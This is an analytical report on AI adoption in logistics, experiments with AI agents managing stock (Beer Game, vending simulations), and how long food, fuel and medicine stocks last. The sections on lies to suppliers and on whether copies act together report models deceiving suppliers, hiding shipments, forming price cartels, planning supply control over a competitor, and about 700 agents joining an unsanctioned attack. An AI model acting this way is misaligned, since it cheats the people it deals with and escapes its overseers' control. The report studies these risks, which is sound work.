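Analysts describe current practice as well short of full autonomy. According to MH&L's *Warehouses Moving to Operational Deployment of AI*, the research firm Gartner calls the warehouse agents of 2026 "suggestive and semiautonomous", meaning that they recommend tasks or partly carry them out under human oversight. *AI Hasn’t Fully Paid Off Yet in Logistics. But It Will* (Fink, Distler and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at 30 leading logistics companies for the consultancy BCG. Ninety-seven per cent called AI a strategic priority, but almost none could point to a financial return.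 At the top level of BCG's scale, agents, autonomous vehicles and warehouse robots run much of a company's network under human oversight. BCG finds that no logistics company operates at that level today, though it sells advice on reaching it and so has a reason to stress how much work remains.

The head of innovation and trend research at the delivery company DHL makes much the same distinction in MHW Magazine's *Logistics enters new AI era as systems begin acting autonomously* (2026). He or she says AI has until now helped people do their tasks more efficiently, and describes action as "the next chapter".

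### Official statistics

Statistical offices, which survey firms of all sizes and have nothing to sell, report much lower figures. *Transport & storage firms boost AI use by 11 points* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the UK's Office for National Statistics found 27.1 per cent of transport and storage firms using AI, up 11 percentage points since the previous December. Of those users, 29.8 per cent applied it to improving business operations, or about 8 per cent of all firms in the sector. AI had changed data analysis the most, followed by administration and design, and very little of this use appears to involve dispatching.

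In the United States, 19.8 per cent of firms reported using AI in the survey period ending 3 May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees and around 14 per cent in retail. Wholesalers are below the national rate, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026), and transport also lags, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

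The Census Bureau's working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that American firms that had adopted AI most often used it in sales and marketing (52 per cent), strategy and business development (45 per cent) and information technology (41 per cent). Two thirds of adopters used it only to assist people with their tasks. Only 2 per cent of firms reported that AI had led them to cut jobs, so there is little evidence yet for the second premise, that companies let go of the people who used to make the decisions.

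These figures could understate the role of software in logistics. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, and since November 2025 has asked about any business function. A grocer who uses a chatbot to write advertisements now counts as an AI user, but one whose ordering software has contained a learned forecast for ten years may answer no because nobody in the shop thinks of it as AI. A report by the freight company Uber Freight claims that firms with leading transport, warehouse and planning software have used AI for years "whether they know it or not". Yet more than a third of the managers in an April 2025 Indago survey called themselves unfamiliar with AI or sceptical of it, according to Food Logistics' *Uber Freight Report Details Future of AI in Logistics*. Uber Freight has a commercial reason to define AI broadly, but its point about old software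 seems right.

A more serious problem is that these figures are mostly counts of firms, while leverage depends on the share of goods that AI handles. Suppose one grocery chain sells half of a country's food and 999 independent shops sell the other half. If only the chain uses AI, adoption is 0.1 per cent measured by firms and 50 per cent measured by food sold. In the working paper, the 18 per cent of American firms that used AI in the winter of 2025–26 employed 32 per cent of the workers, which hints at how much this matters. The MIT and Mecalux survey leaves out small firms, so it is a poor guide to the number of companies using AI but perhaps a better one to the share of goods that pass through automated warehouses.

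However, large firms don't necessarily use AI widely. Deloitte surveyed 210 transport executives, 82 per cent of them from companies with revenues above $1 billion. Three quarters of the companies had piloted or implemented at least one generative AI tool (a program that produces text, images or plans), but only 34 per cent of the uses they had identified had spread broadly through the organisation.

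### Amazon, Walmart and Blue Yonder

Automation has spread unevenly within Amazon. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the company had more than a million warehouse robots and a staff of over 1.5 million. Most of the robots carry things. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, relays an interview in which Scott Dresser, vice president of Amazon Robotics, said that only several thousand robotic arms can pick up products or parcels.

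Software has its fullest control over the traffic of the mobile robots. When Amazon announced its millionth robot, it introduced DeepFleet, a set of AI models that coordinates the robots' movements across more than 300 sites, and claimed that it shortens their travel time by 10 per cent. In *DeepFleet* (2025), Amazon Robotics describes four model designs trained on the positions, goals and interactions of hundreds of thousands of robots, and tests how well each predicts the fleet's behaviour. Good predictions are useful for directing traffic, but the tests don't measure the claimed reduction in travel time, so the 10 per cent remains the company's own figure.

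DeepFleet affects how quickly a shelf reaches the worker who needs something from it, but not what Amazon buys or sells. Managers could presumably stop the robots, but staff would then have to walk through a building laid out for machines. Workers at the stations have even less control, since they wait for the shelves to come to them. Brian Greenwood, a business professor at George Mason University, told Ars Technica that a machine working beside people can impose the pace of the task.

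Amazon still depends on people for picking items from shelves. Its Vulcan arm, which can sense force, reaches into crowded compartments at the top and bottom of the shelves. Between January and March 2025 it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9 per cent. But the system had already passed about 19.4 per cent of requests to people because it couldn't plan a way to get the item out. If it attempted all the rest, it completed about 73 of every 100 requests. Amazon expects to more than double its number of arms in 2026 and to extend the use of Vulcan in 2027, so the share of work that needs human hands will probably fall. For now, an AI couldn't keep Amazon's warehouses running without people.

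Amazon's language-based tools mostly advise or take instructions. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), an announcement on Amazon's website, describes Project Eluna as an agent that helps operators make better-informed decisions, which at least on paper leaves the final say with the operator. *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the company unveiled a mobile robot in June 2026 that responds to conversational prompts. There is reason to treat such announcements with care. Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system for coordinating several robotic arms, in October 2025, and by 25 February 2026 had added a note to the same page that it no longer used the system in its operations.

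Walmart has an inventory system that moves surplus goods between stores. It also has two tools, Load Planner and Dispatcher, that help plan truck routes around weather and traffic, according to Muratorplus' *AI samo zamawia towar, kieruje robotami i wybiera promocje?*, a Polish trade article. According to the same article, AI agents at retailers more generally can place orders automatically in certain scenarios, usually with limited human supervision, though this is an early phase of commercial use.

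A software supplier can introduce such agents to many companies at once. Blue Yonder, which sells supply chain software, has separate agents for warehouses, transport and inventory. *Supply chain operations turns agentic* (Hof, 2026) quotes Blue Yonder's head of generative AI, Chris Burchett, as saying that they have grown from monitoring to "more autonomous actions". For example, if a warehouse has too little stock to fill its orders, an agent can set the priorities and act on them, which lets it favour some recipients over others. Burchett says the agents work alongside people, but how much a person can overrule depends on how each customer sets the system up. The interview comes from Blue Yonder's own event series, so it is better evidence of what the company wants to sell than of what its customers have switched on.

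### Food, fuel and medicine

Few figures separate essential goods from other goods. The 2025 MIT and Mecalux sample included food, energy and pharmaceutical companies, but the headline percentages combine them with car makers and textile firms. McKinsey's *Digital logistics*, a survey of companies that ship goods, gives the clearest breakdown. Shippers in energy, industrials and materials led in the use of digital tools. Healthcare companies had the fewest digital and generative AI tools in use and the lowest expectations of adding more within three years.

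Medicine appears to be the least exposed of the three, but the evidence is thin. Among companies with revenues below $500 million, healthcare firms were some of the most digitally mature, the reverse of the overall pattern. A drug maker that uses little AI may also hire a warehouse operator or haulier that uses a lot, and its medicines would then depend on that contractor's software.

The categories are too broad to show much about fuel. One groups energy companies with makers of machinery and chemicals, and "digital tool" could mean anything from a live map of shipments to a program that decides which filling station gets the next tanker.

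The best-known deployments are in food, at Walmart and other large grocers. The supermarket group SPAR Austria's AI forecasts are over 90 per cent accurate in selected categories and pilots, according to Muratorplus. Such forecasts influence how much food a shop holds even if a person signs every order. The 14 per cent adoption rate among American retailers covers clothes and furniture shops as well as grocers, and gives a corner shop the same weight as a national chain. Neither source gives the share of a country's food that depends on AI forecasts.

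### Shared suppliers and shared models

There is less evidence for the third premise, that different companies' systems run on a few shared models, than for the first. None of the survey results above shows what share of food, fuel or medicine is moved using each supplier's software, let alone each underlying model. In the British figures, which come closest, 13.3 per cent of transport and storage firms that use AI had bought external software, 12.6 per cent used free software and 12.4 per cent had developed their own. No approach dominates, but the figures don't identify the products, and a haulier's own program may still use the same language model as a rival's.

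Blue Yonder's choice of model shows how companies could come to share one. Burchett said that the company had selected Nvidia's Nemotron models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. NVIDIA's *Multi-Agent Warehouse AI Command Layer Enables Operational Excellence and Supply Chain Intelligence* describes the chip maker's free design for a layer of agents that sits above a company's existing warehouse and accounting systems. The agents handle equipment, staffing, safety, forecasting and documents, and supervisors can question them in ordinary language. A company could therefore keep its old software, and its old supplier's name on the screen, while a new model advised on the work or ran it.

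Counting suppliers could then understate the risk of a shared failure. Suppose ten grocers of equal size split evenly between five software vendors. A fault at one vendor would affect two grocers (outages at logistics suppliers have already hit several customers at once). But if four of the five vendors build on the same model, eight of the ten grocers share its flaws.

Vendors may modify the shared models they use, however. Blue Yonder also plans to train smaller models of its own, which Burchett expects to be faster and cheaper, and its rivals could do the same with different data. This training might remove a flaw from only some vendors' versions, or from none. Amazon went further and trained DeepFleet on the movements of its own robots. A grocer's ordering agent would have little in common with it. The largest firms can afford to build separate systems like this, but smaller ones will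 more often rent what their supplier offers, so shared models may spread furthest among the companies that adopt AI last.

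## Experiments with AI agents that manage stock

Few companies let an AI agent spend money without approval, so surveys can't show what would happen if many did. Researchers have tried it in simulations, where an agent runs a warehouse or a shop for months of simulated time and its mistakes do no real harm. A bad result can mean that the agent is incompetent, unstable or misaligned. An incompetent agent does the job badly on average. An unstable agent does well in one run and badly in the next on the same task. A misaligned agent knows what its users want and works towards something else. To tell these apart, a tester needs many runs, a person or a simple formula to compare the agent with, and a record of what the agent knew when it acted.

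### The Beer Game with AI players

The most detailed experiment replaces the four players of the Beer Game with AI agents. Every week the retailer, wholesaler and distributor each choose how many cases of beer to order, and the factory chooses how many to brew. The players can't talk to each other. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs its owner 50 cents a week, and each case that a player owes but can't deliver costs a dollar a week.

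Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from then on. The game would be easy for anyone who could see this, but only the retailer does. The factory has to guess at customer demand from the distributor's orders, which reflect the guesses of everyone further down the chain.

Long and colleagues gave all four positions to copies of the same language model and ran each set-up 30 times. They compared the results with those of 12 groups at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with more than 100 students in total. In the best set-up, the agents had a spending limit and a central program gave them all data on what customers were buying. Their costs were 80 per cent below the students' average.

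The students' average is a generous yardstick. The 80 per cent comes from a 20-week version of the game, in which the agents spent $652 and the students $3,207. The researchers had already left out one group that ran up costs of $208,920, but four of the remaining eleven still did very badly and pulled the average up. The median group spent $1,735 and the best one $696. So the agents did about 62 per cent better than a typical group and slightly better than the best. (The paper's text credits this result to a model called Qwen-3 4B, while its list of results names Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. Both are small models from the same family.)

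The last column of the table shows how much the runs of the longer, 25-week version differ, measured as the standard deviation of the total cost divided by the mean.

| Agents in all four positions | Mean cost | Worst of 30 runs | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
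| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after shared training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

Seven student groups played this version, and the researchers left out one whose costs were almost $80,000. GPT-5 mini's average run was worse than the games of four of the remaining six groups, and Qwen-3 4B's average run cost almost exactly as much as the best group's game ($1,583). Older models did much worse. In the shorter game, GPT-4o mini's costs were more than twice the students' average, and Microsoft's Phi-4 broke basic ordering rules in over a quarter of cases. Better models seem to mostly remove the problem of incompetence on this task.

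Small changes in wording also mattered more than the paper suggests. The researchers replaced the instruction to minimise total costs with one to minimise a weighted average of stock and late-delivery costs. This raised GPT-5 mini's costs by 22 per cent and those of the Qwen model in the shorter game by 70 per cent, while it lowered Llama 4 Maverick's by 15 per cent. The researchers nonetheless call the effect on advanced models negligible. A planner who rephrased a goal without meaning to change it could get quite different orders.

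### How small differences grow

The usual bullwhip ratio compares how much orders swing from week to week at two neighbouring stages. For agent bullwhip, Long and colleagues hold the week fixed and compare the same week across repeated runs:

agent bullwhip ratio = variance across runs of a stage's orders in one week ÷ variance across runs of the orders it receives in that week

Suppose the wholesaler's order in week 15 has a standard deviation of 2 cases across the 30 runs, and the distributor's has a standard deviation of 6. The variances are 4 and 36, so the ratio is 9. A ratio above 1 means the differences between runs increase up the chain. They can also increase over time at a single stage, because an unusual order in week 5 leaves that stage with too much or too little beer in week 8, and the agent reacts to the surplus or shortage.

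With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, while the distributor's and the factory's differed a great deal, and more so in later weeks. The researchers then kept customer demand at four cases a week, so there was no change for anyone to react to, but the orders still diverged between runs. A fixed formula would have given the same orders in all 30 runs.

A simplified model in the paper shows how little it takes. Each stage uses the order-up-to rule, but its target is off by a random amount each week. A target that is one case too high this week adds a case to this week's order and, if the target is right again next week, takes a case off the next one. One error has therefore disturbed two orders, and the stage above treats both as demand. At each further stage the variance grows by at least a factor of

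Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

where θ is the number of weeks of demand that the target covers and λ is the weight that the forecast gives to the latest order. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If the errors at every stage have a standard deviation of one case, the variance at the factory is at least 2 × (1 + 2.6 + 2.6² + 2.6³), or about 56, which is a standard deviation of 7.5 cases. The model assumes that the errors are independent and lets orders fall below zero, so it explains the pattern without predicting its exact size.

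### Voting, spending limits and training

Long and colleagues sampled the model 10 times for every order and took the most common answer, then tried 100 samples, and neither reduced the spread. If the model's errors were independent, averaging ten answers would shrink them to about a third and averaging a hundred to a tenth, and the factory's orders would have settled down. The researchers conclude that the errors are mostly systematic. The model over-orders when deliveries are late and neglects the beer already on its way, and because most samples share these errors, taking the most common answer does not remove them. For the same reason, a company that has a second copy of a model check the first one's orders would catch random mistakes but miss those the copies share.

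A spending limit worked much better. The researchers capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand, which stopped it from placing a huge order in response to a shortage. This cut Qwen-3 4B's mean cost by 22 per cent and the cost of its worst run by 45 per cent. In the shorter game, a spending limit cut costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick.

The researchers could choose a sensible cap because they had set the demand themselves. A real wholesaler has to guess demand, and a cap based on normal sales could stop it from buying enough when people need more. The cap only prevents an agent from buying too much, so it would not stop one from deliberately causing a shortage by buying too little. For food or medicine, a minimum order would be the more important limit.

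Training with group relative policy optimisation gave the best results. The model plays many games, and the software strengthens the decisions from games that went better than the others and weakens those from games that went worse. One shared model learned from all four positions at once. It practised on randomly generated demand and then played the standard game, where its mean cost fell from $1,585 to $952 and the cost of its worst run fell from $2,847 to $1,353. No stage ordered as many as 100 cases.

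When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each position on that position's own costs, the models did worse than with no training. The researchers conclude that agents need information about the costs of the whole chain, but the version of shared training that worked best also scored each decision on the costs of the position that made it. The clear difference was that four positions shared one model and pooled their experience. The separate models may also have done badly because each saw only a quarter of the games. If sharing a model also helps outside a game, a grocer, its wholesaler and its supplier would all have a commercial reason to use the same one. The argument for correlated defection depends on companies sharing a model, and the deployment surveys barely measure whether they do.

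Instability would also make a slow decline harder to notice. Suppose an updated agent raised costs by 10 per cent. With 26 per cent variation between runs, a tester who accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm would need about 106 games with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. With the trained model's 13 per cent variation, about 27 games would be enough. Testers can run a simulation that many times, but a grocer cannot repeat the same week of trading to compare versions.

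### Newer models running vending machines

Most companies already use a formula to calculate orders, so an AI agent would replace that formula. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models with a program of this kind. In the simulation, one agent runs 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. It chooses among 1,372 products, sets prices, waits three days for deliveries and pays 35 yuan each time it sends someone to refill a machine. Simulated customer demand is based on six months of sales from 99 real machines. The comparison program uses the order-up-to rule, with some simple steps for choosing products and adjusting prices.

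The rule finished with about 211,000 yuan. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 and beat the rule in all three of its runs. GLM-5.3-Flash averaged 148,000, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 134,000, Claude Sonnet 5.5 103,000 and Kimi K3 92,000, and none of their twelve runs beat the rule. Judging by the paper's figures, GPT-6.1 Sol used roughly $240 worth of computing per run, far less than the extra 98,000 yuan. Results like these would give a company good reason to hand over the job, but only to the right model. The researchers did not check their assumptions about how customers respond to prices against real sales, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to real businesses.

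The weaker models' failures look a lot like a supply problem. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing, but its machines were empty on a quarter of all machine-days, and both it and Kimi K3 left machines empty while the warehouse held the right products. In one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times and bought 80 more units of an item that wasn't selling when 2,158 were already in the warehouse. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out stock that it didn't have, corrected the mistake, and repeated it five days later. When a machine is empty and the warehouse is full, a customer can't tell whether the cause is poor planning or deliberate withholding, but the agents' logs suggest poor planning.

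Newer models still produce unstable results. Kimi K3's final result varied by 46 per cent between runs, and the results of three of the other models varied by around 11 per cent. The rule's results varied by about 1 per cent, even when the researchers changed the random demand.

In the best-known test of this kind, Backlund and Petersson's (2025) *Vending-Bench*, a single agent ran one simulated vending machine. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't work out how to stock the machine, searched for a support team that didn't exist and emailed a formal notice that the business was closing. When the daily fees continued, it complained about unauthorised charges. The current version, by the testing company Andon Labs, gives an agent $500 and a simulated year. It also added adversarial suppliers and delays, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Scores have risen quickly. Claude Opus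 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in early 2026, according to Futurism. GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with $15,515, and its score had a margin of about 7 per cent either way, compared with 19 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol has since come close to the lead with $14,428.

AI agents have made money more easily in simulations than in real shops. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of its Claude model, named Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money, that Claudius claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and that staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. In a second phase the company used newer models and added sites in New York and London. The Decoder reported that the business became profitable, but that the agent still made legal mistakes and customers could still manipulate it.

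### Lies to suppliers and price cartels

The vending tests also give the clearest evidence of misconduct. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its written reasoning shows that it made the number up. All three models lied to suppliers by this test. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the reduced amounts. In another, after its existing supplier refused a discount, it told a new supplier that the existing one was charging the discounted prices, and the new supplier matched them. Grok 4.7 wrote into its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept selling stock that it had promised to withdraw, which would be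 far more serious if the stock were medicine.

The models had the true figures and used false ones, so this was more than incompetence. The misalignment was also limited. The agents made money as instructed, though by means their developers presumably didn't want. A grocer's agent that behaved this way would cheat suppliers but keep the shelves full, because it needs goods to sell. To withhold goods from customers in order to control them, an agent would have to give up the goal it was given, and no agent in these tests is reported to have done that. Lying also isn't necessary for success, since GPT-6 Astra has the highest score and Andon Labs says it never lied.

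Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into its wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In its reasoning, the model called this "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The plan was still a way of making more money, but it shows that a model can come up with the idea of using supplies to control someone unprompted.

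Some agents have colluded when several of them ran machines at the same location and could email each other. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in early 2026. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations at Andon Labs, and Opus 5 proposed or joined one in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. A company that updates its ordering software could therefore get an agent whose ethical behavior is quite different from that of the one it tested. Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5, but it still lied to suppliers.

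The cartels were unstable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Human cartels usually have the same problem, because each member earns more by cheating. A joint refusal to deliver would be even harder to sustain, because every participating agent would lose its sales immediately, while a price cartel is profitable for its members from the first day.

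It is unclear how much of this would carry over to real companies. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that they behaved worse with rivals than when running a machine alone. They may have treated the lies as moves in a game. But Andon Labs' co-founder doubts that models distinguish simulation from reality reliably enough for the difference to restrain them. A real ordering agent would also have competitors, a way to send messages and little supervision of each email.

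### Whether many copies would act together

In the Beer Game, copies of one model ran the whole supply chain and could not communicate. They showed no sign of a plan, but they had the same bad habits, and one copy's excessive order led the next copy to order too much, a small example of a shared breakdown. The agents in the vending games came closer to a shared plan because they agreed on prices by email, but there were only a few of them and each already had the same goal.

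The largest known case of AI agents acting together comes from outside logistics. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unsanctioned attack on another company. That weakens the argument that agents meant to be isolated will stay isolated. But those agents belonged to one developer, were working on the same kind of test and had found a way to exchange messages, and even so some 500 did not join. Ordering agents at rival grocers have different owners, data and instructions, and each gains at its rival's expense.

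A closer experiment would put agents in charge of several competing wholesalers, let them communicate, make the goods scarce and essential, and give the agents something to gain by withholding deliveries. It should test both copies of a single model and models from different developers, because results from one group might not apply to the other.

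## How long food, fuel and medicine stocks last

If AI agents stopped ordering goods, people would live off what was already in their cupboards and in nearby shops, filling stations and pharmacies. How fast an AI gained leverage would depend on how long those stocks lasted. Governments and companies publish some figures on stock levels, and strikes in Britain in 2000 and Brazil in 2018 show what happens when goods are available but nobody delivers them.

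### The arithmetic of running out

The formula for days of cover is

T = S / D

where S is the stock and D is normal daily use. A shop that has 1,000 tins and sells 100 a day has ten days of cover. In a real disruption, though, some lorries usually get through and worried customers buy more, so a fuller version is

T = S / (kD − R)

where k is the rate of buying as a multiple of normal (1.5 means 50 per cent more) and R is the amount that still arrives each day. If R is at least as large as kD, the stock never runs out.

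| Deliveries | Buying | Days until the shop is empty |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10 |
| Half | Normal | 1,000 ÷ (100 − 50) = 20 |
| Half | Up by 50% | 1,000 ÷ (150 − 50) = 10 |
| None | Up by 50% | 1,000 ÷ 150 = 6.7 |

A 50 per cent rise in buying offsets half the deliveries. It would empty the shop in 20 days even if every delivery arrived on time, because customers would take 150 tins a day and the lorries would bring only 100.

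Small shortfalls take much longer to hurt anyone than a full stoppage does. If a shop holds 1,000 tins and sells 100 a day, an AI that sent it only 95 a day would take 200 days to empty it, provided nobody ordered more to make up the difference. But after 100 days the shop would have only 500 tins left, and a full stoppage would then empty it in five days instead of ten.

Panic buying mostly moves food from shops to homes. If customers buy 1,000 tins in 6.7 days but eat at the normal rate, they eat 667 and store 333 at home. The tins still last the town ten days in total, but people who shopped late may have none.

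### Only stock beyond the break counts

Stock helps people only if it is on their side of the point where goods stop moving. Suppose a town has three days of food in its homes, two in its shops and ten in the grocers' warehouses. If the factories stop shipping, the town has 15 days of food. If the lorries between warehouse and shop stop, it has five, because the warehouse food can't reach the shops. If the shops can't open either, it has three.

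A national reserve is usually the stock furthest from the user. In the formula it belongs in R, because it helps only as fast as people can physically bring it to users. The amount they can bring each day is its release rate. For example, a country might have 90 days of petrol in its reserve and four in its filling stations. If its refineries fail, the country might last about 94 days if tankers carry the reserve to the stations. If nobody dispatches the tankers, the release rate is zero and the country lasts four days.

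If the AI systems running logistics defected together, deliveries could break down at several stages at once, leaving people with only the stock nearest to them. The breakdown might even occur inside a warehouse that stores its goods in scattered locations, where workers rely on software to find items.

### Food

According to *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026), a review by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, just-in-time delivery leaves shops with little or no food beyond what is on display. Manufacturers and cold stores hold some stock. About half of the food people in Britain eat passes through the cold chain, a network of refrigerated warehouses and lorries that depends on the power grid and on software to monitor temperatures.

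*Is the UK's food supply hanging in the balance?* (2013), by the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, cites industry estimates from 2012 that British grocers held about ten days of food in their warehouses, assuming normal demand and no new supplies. The estimates are 14 years old and leave out some smaller retailers, as well as fresh and chilled foods that never go into storage. The *United Kingdom Food Security Report 2024* (2024), published by Defra, the British food ministry, describes low stocks as the prevailing model for many businesses. Defra acknowledges a gap in the data on how many firms keep larger buffers.

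A company can't make its stock of fresh food last much longer by buying more. If lettuce keeps for a week and the company buys a month's supply, it can sell only about a week's worth before the rest spoils.

Homes may hold more food than shops do. The National Audit Office's *Government must engage more with households, communities and industry* cites a 2025 survey in which 66 per cent of respondents said they had enough non-perishable food that needed no cooking to last their household about three days. These were their own estimates. Many probably also had rice, pasta or frozen food, which would extend their supply if the gas and electricity stayed on.

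Britain has no national food reserve. *Nine Meals from Anarchy* (2008), a lecture by Andrew Simms of the think tank nef, says officials kept secret stocks of basics such as biscuits and flour until the early 1990s. The trade magazine Asian Trader reports that the government doesn't require large wholesalers to hold buffer stocks, while Norway and Sweden have begun to rebuild emergency reserves of grain and other food.

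National figures can look reassuring because they include food that still has to be processed. In 2008 the US agriculture department estimated that American wheat stocks would last 35 days. The American Bakers Association said its members had 24 days' supply, compared with a more typical three months. Even three months' supply would not feed a town unless lorries could take the wheat to a mill, the flour to a bakery and the bread to a shop.

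### Where "three days of food" comes from

Campaigners and newspapers often claim that a modern country is three days from running out of food. The British version dates from the fuel protests of September 2000. Simms writes that supermarkets told ministers at the height of the protests that the shelves could be bare within three days, or "nine meals from anarchy". He gives no source for the warning and dates it to August, before the British protests began.

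Newspapers from the time partly support him. Elliott, in *Panic buyers force stores to ration food*, reported that food industry chiefs had warned ministers of shortages by the weekend without immediate fuel supplies. In The Independent, supermarkets also warned that shelves could be empty by then. Shops began rationing on about Wednesday 13 September, roughly three days before the weekend. But by then the protests at refineries had lasted nearly a week and panic buying had thinned the shelves, so the feared shortages would have come on day nine, counting from the first blockade. The food industry also had a reason to sound alarmed, since ministers were deciding whether to give it priority for fuel.

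The phrase about nine meals is older than Simms's lecture. A newspaper article copied on the blog Circle of 13 in June 2008 credits it to Lord Cameron of Dillington, the first head of the government's Countryside Agency. The Sunday Times (2004) reported that the security service MI5 used a shorter version, four meals or 48 hours, as a maxim about public disorder. The newspaper gave no stock figures to support it and asked whether MI5 was exaggerating to justify its growing budget.

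Alan McKinnon, a professor of logistics, made a more careful estimate of what would happen if British road haulage stopped completely. After five days, shops would have run out of most groceries, half of all cars would have no fuel, and hospitals would have suspended all elective surgery (McKinnon, 2011, *Life without Trucks*). He assumed no panic buying and expected the reality to be far worse. The trade magazine Commercial Motor commissioned his original study in 2004 for its National Truck Week, a campaign to show the public how vital lorries are. The British Retail Consortium called the idea of rationing after three days "wrong" and "panic-mongering", according to Resilience's *Haulier strike could halt UK, says report*.

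The American claim has a similar origin. *When Trucks Stop, America Stops* (2019), a paper by the American Trucking Associations, the industry's lobby group, argues that any disruption to truck traffic would quickly cause economic instability. Supply Chain Dive quoted a warning of "substantial shortages" of food in as little as three days.

McKinnon's five days and the grocers' ten are compatible, because the ten days of stock are in warehouses and help if imports or factories stop, but not if the lorries do. Three days is a plausible time for the first gaps to appear on shop shelves when lorries stop and customers panic. None of these sources shows that people would run out of food in three days, which also depends on what they have at home. Full Fact found no evidence for the claim in the parliamentary report behind the headlines it checked. It also cited Cranfield University interviews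 in which food company managers said retailers had coped well with the 2000 crisis, though these managers were partly judging their own work.

### Fuel

Filling stations keep little stock because it is expensive to hold. In Tyrepress' *UK forecourts running on empty* (2012), the Petrol Retailers' Association complained that most independent stations had to pay tax on their fuel within one to three days, so every litre in the tank tied up money. Many stations had also closed, which reduced the country's storage space.

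LBC's *Fall in petrol and diesel stocks at UK filling stations* gives official figures from about 4,900 stations. In the four weeks before war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, their petrol tanks were on average 44 to 47 per cent full, and the average station sold 7,139 litres of petrol a day. At that rate, a station with room for 60,000 litres and a tank 45 per cent full would have 27,000 litres, or about 3.8 days of cover. Busy stations have much less cover, and some take up to three deliveries a day.

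In the next four weeks sales rose to 7,615 litres a day, which makes k about 1.07, while deliveries rose to 7,333. Stocks at each station therefore fell by 282 litres a day, which helped push average petrol stocks down to 36 per cent at the lowest point. Without deliveries, they would have fallen by 7,615 litres a day, 27 times as fast. Stocks in Northern Ireland fell further, to 26 per cent, so the average understates local shortages. According to Share Talk's *UK Petrol Station Stocks Hit Three Year Low Amid Middle East Conflict* (2026), the retailers' association said that some stations sold over 30 per cent more in the first week. At that rate, with no deliveries, the 27,000 litres would last 2.9 days.

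National stocks are far larger, but their reported size depends heavily on what governments count. *Iran war* (2026), an article by the German broadcaster DW, puts India's strategic reserve at about 9.5 days of net oil imports, or 74 days if the stocks of state-run oil companies are included. New Zealand reported 51.8 days of petrol and 41.3 days of diesel on 22 April 2026, but Autofile's *Fuel-supply patterns 'normal'* (2026) explains that these figures included cargoes up to three weeks away by sea. New Zealand's importers need to keep only 28 days of petrol and 21 days of diesel in the country, according to the *Annex*, a plan by the country's business ministry, MBIE.

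Crude oil in a reserve also has to be refined before vehicles can use it. HUSA's *Mobile volume of strategic stocks in 2026* (2026) shows that Hungary's reserve fell from 91 days of stock at the end of February to 44 at the end of March. Petrol stocks fell by 80 per cent in that month and stocks of gas oil, which is mostly diesel, by 73 per cent, while crude stocks fell by only 8 per cent. Hungary could evidently release finished fuel quickly while its transport was working.

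### Medicines

There are far fewer figures for medicine stocks than for fuel stocks, so legal minimums are a better guide than measurements. German law requires pharmacies to hold at least a week's average supply of commonly needed medicines, and full-range wholesalers and hospital pharmacies to hold at least two weeks' supply. If wholesalers stopped delivering, a pharmacy that held the minimum would run out in about seven days at normal demand, or in five if customers collected their medicines 40 per cent faster.

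Patients also keep some medicine at home. Suppose everyone collects a 28-day pack just as the last one runs out. On any day the average patient has two weeks left, but one in 28 takes their last tablet. If pharmacies ran out after a week, a quarter of patients would have no medicine by the end of the second week and three quarters by the end of the fourth. Rationing patients to smaller packs would delay this for some people.

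The average across all medicines is a poor guide to how long a patient's particular medicine would last. Pharmacies order many rarer medicines only when a prescription arrives, so they keep none in stock. If deliveries stopped, patients who need these medicines would have only what they already had at home.

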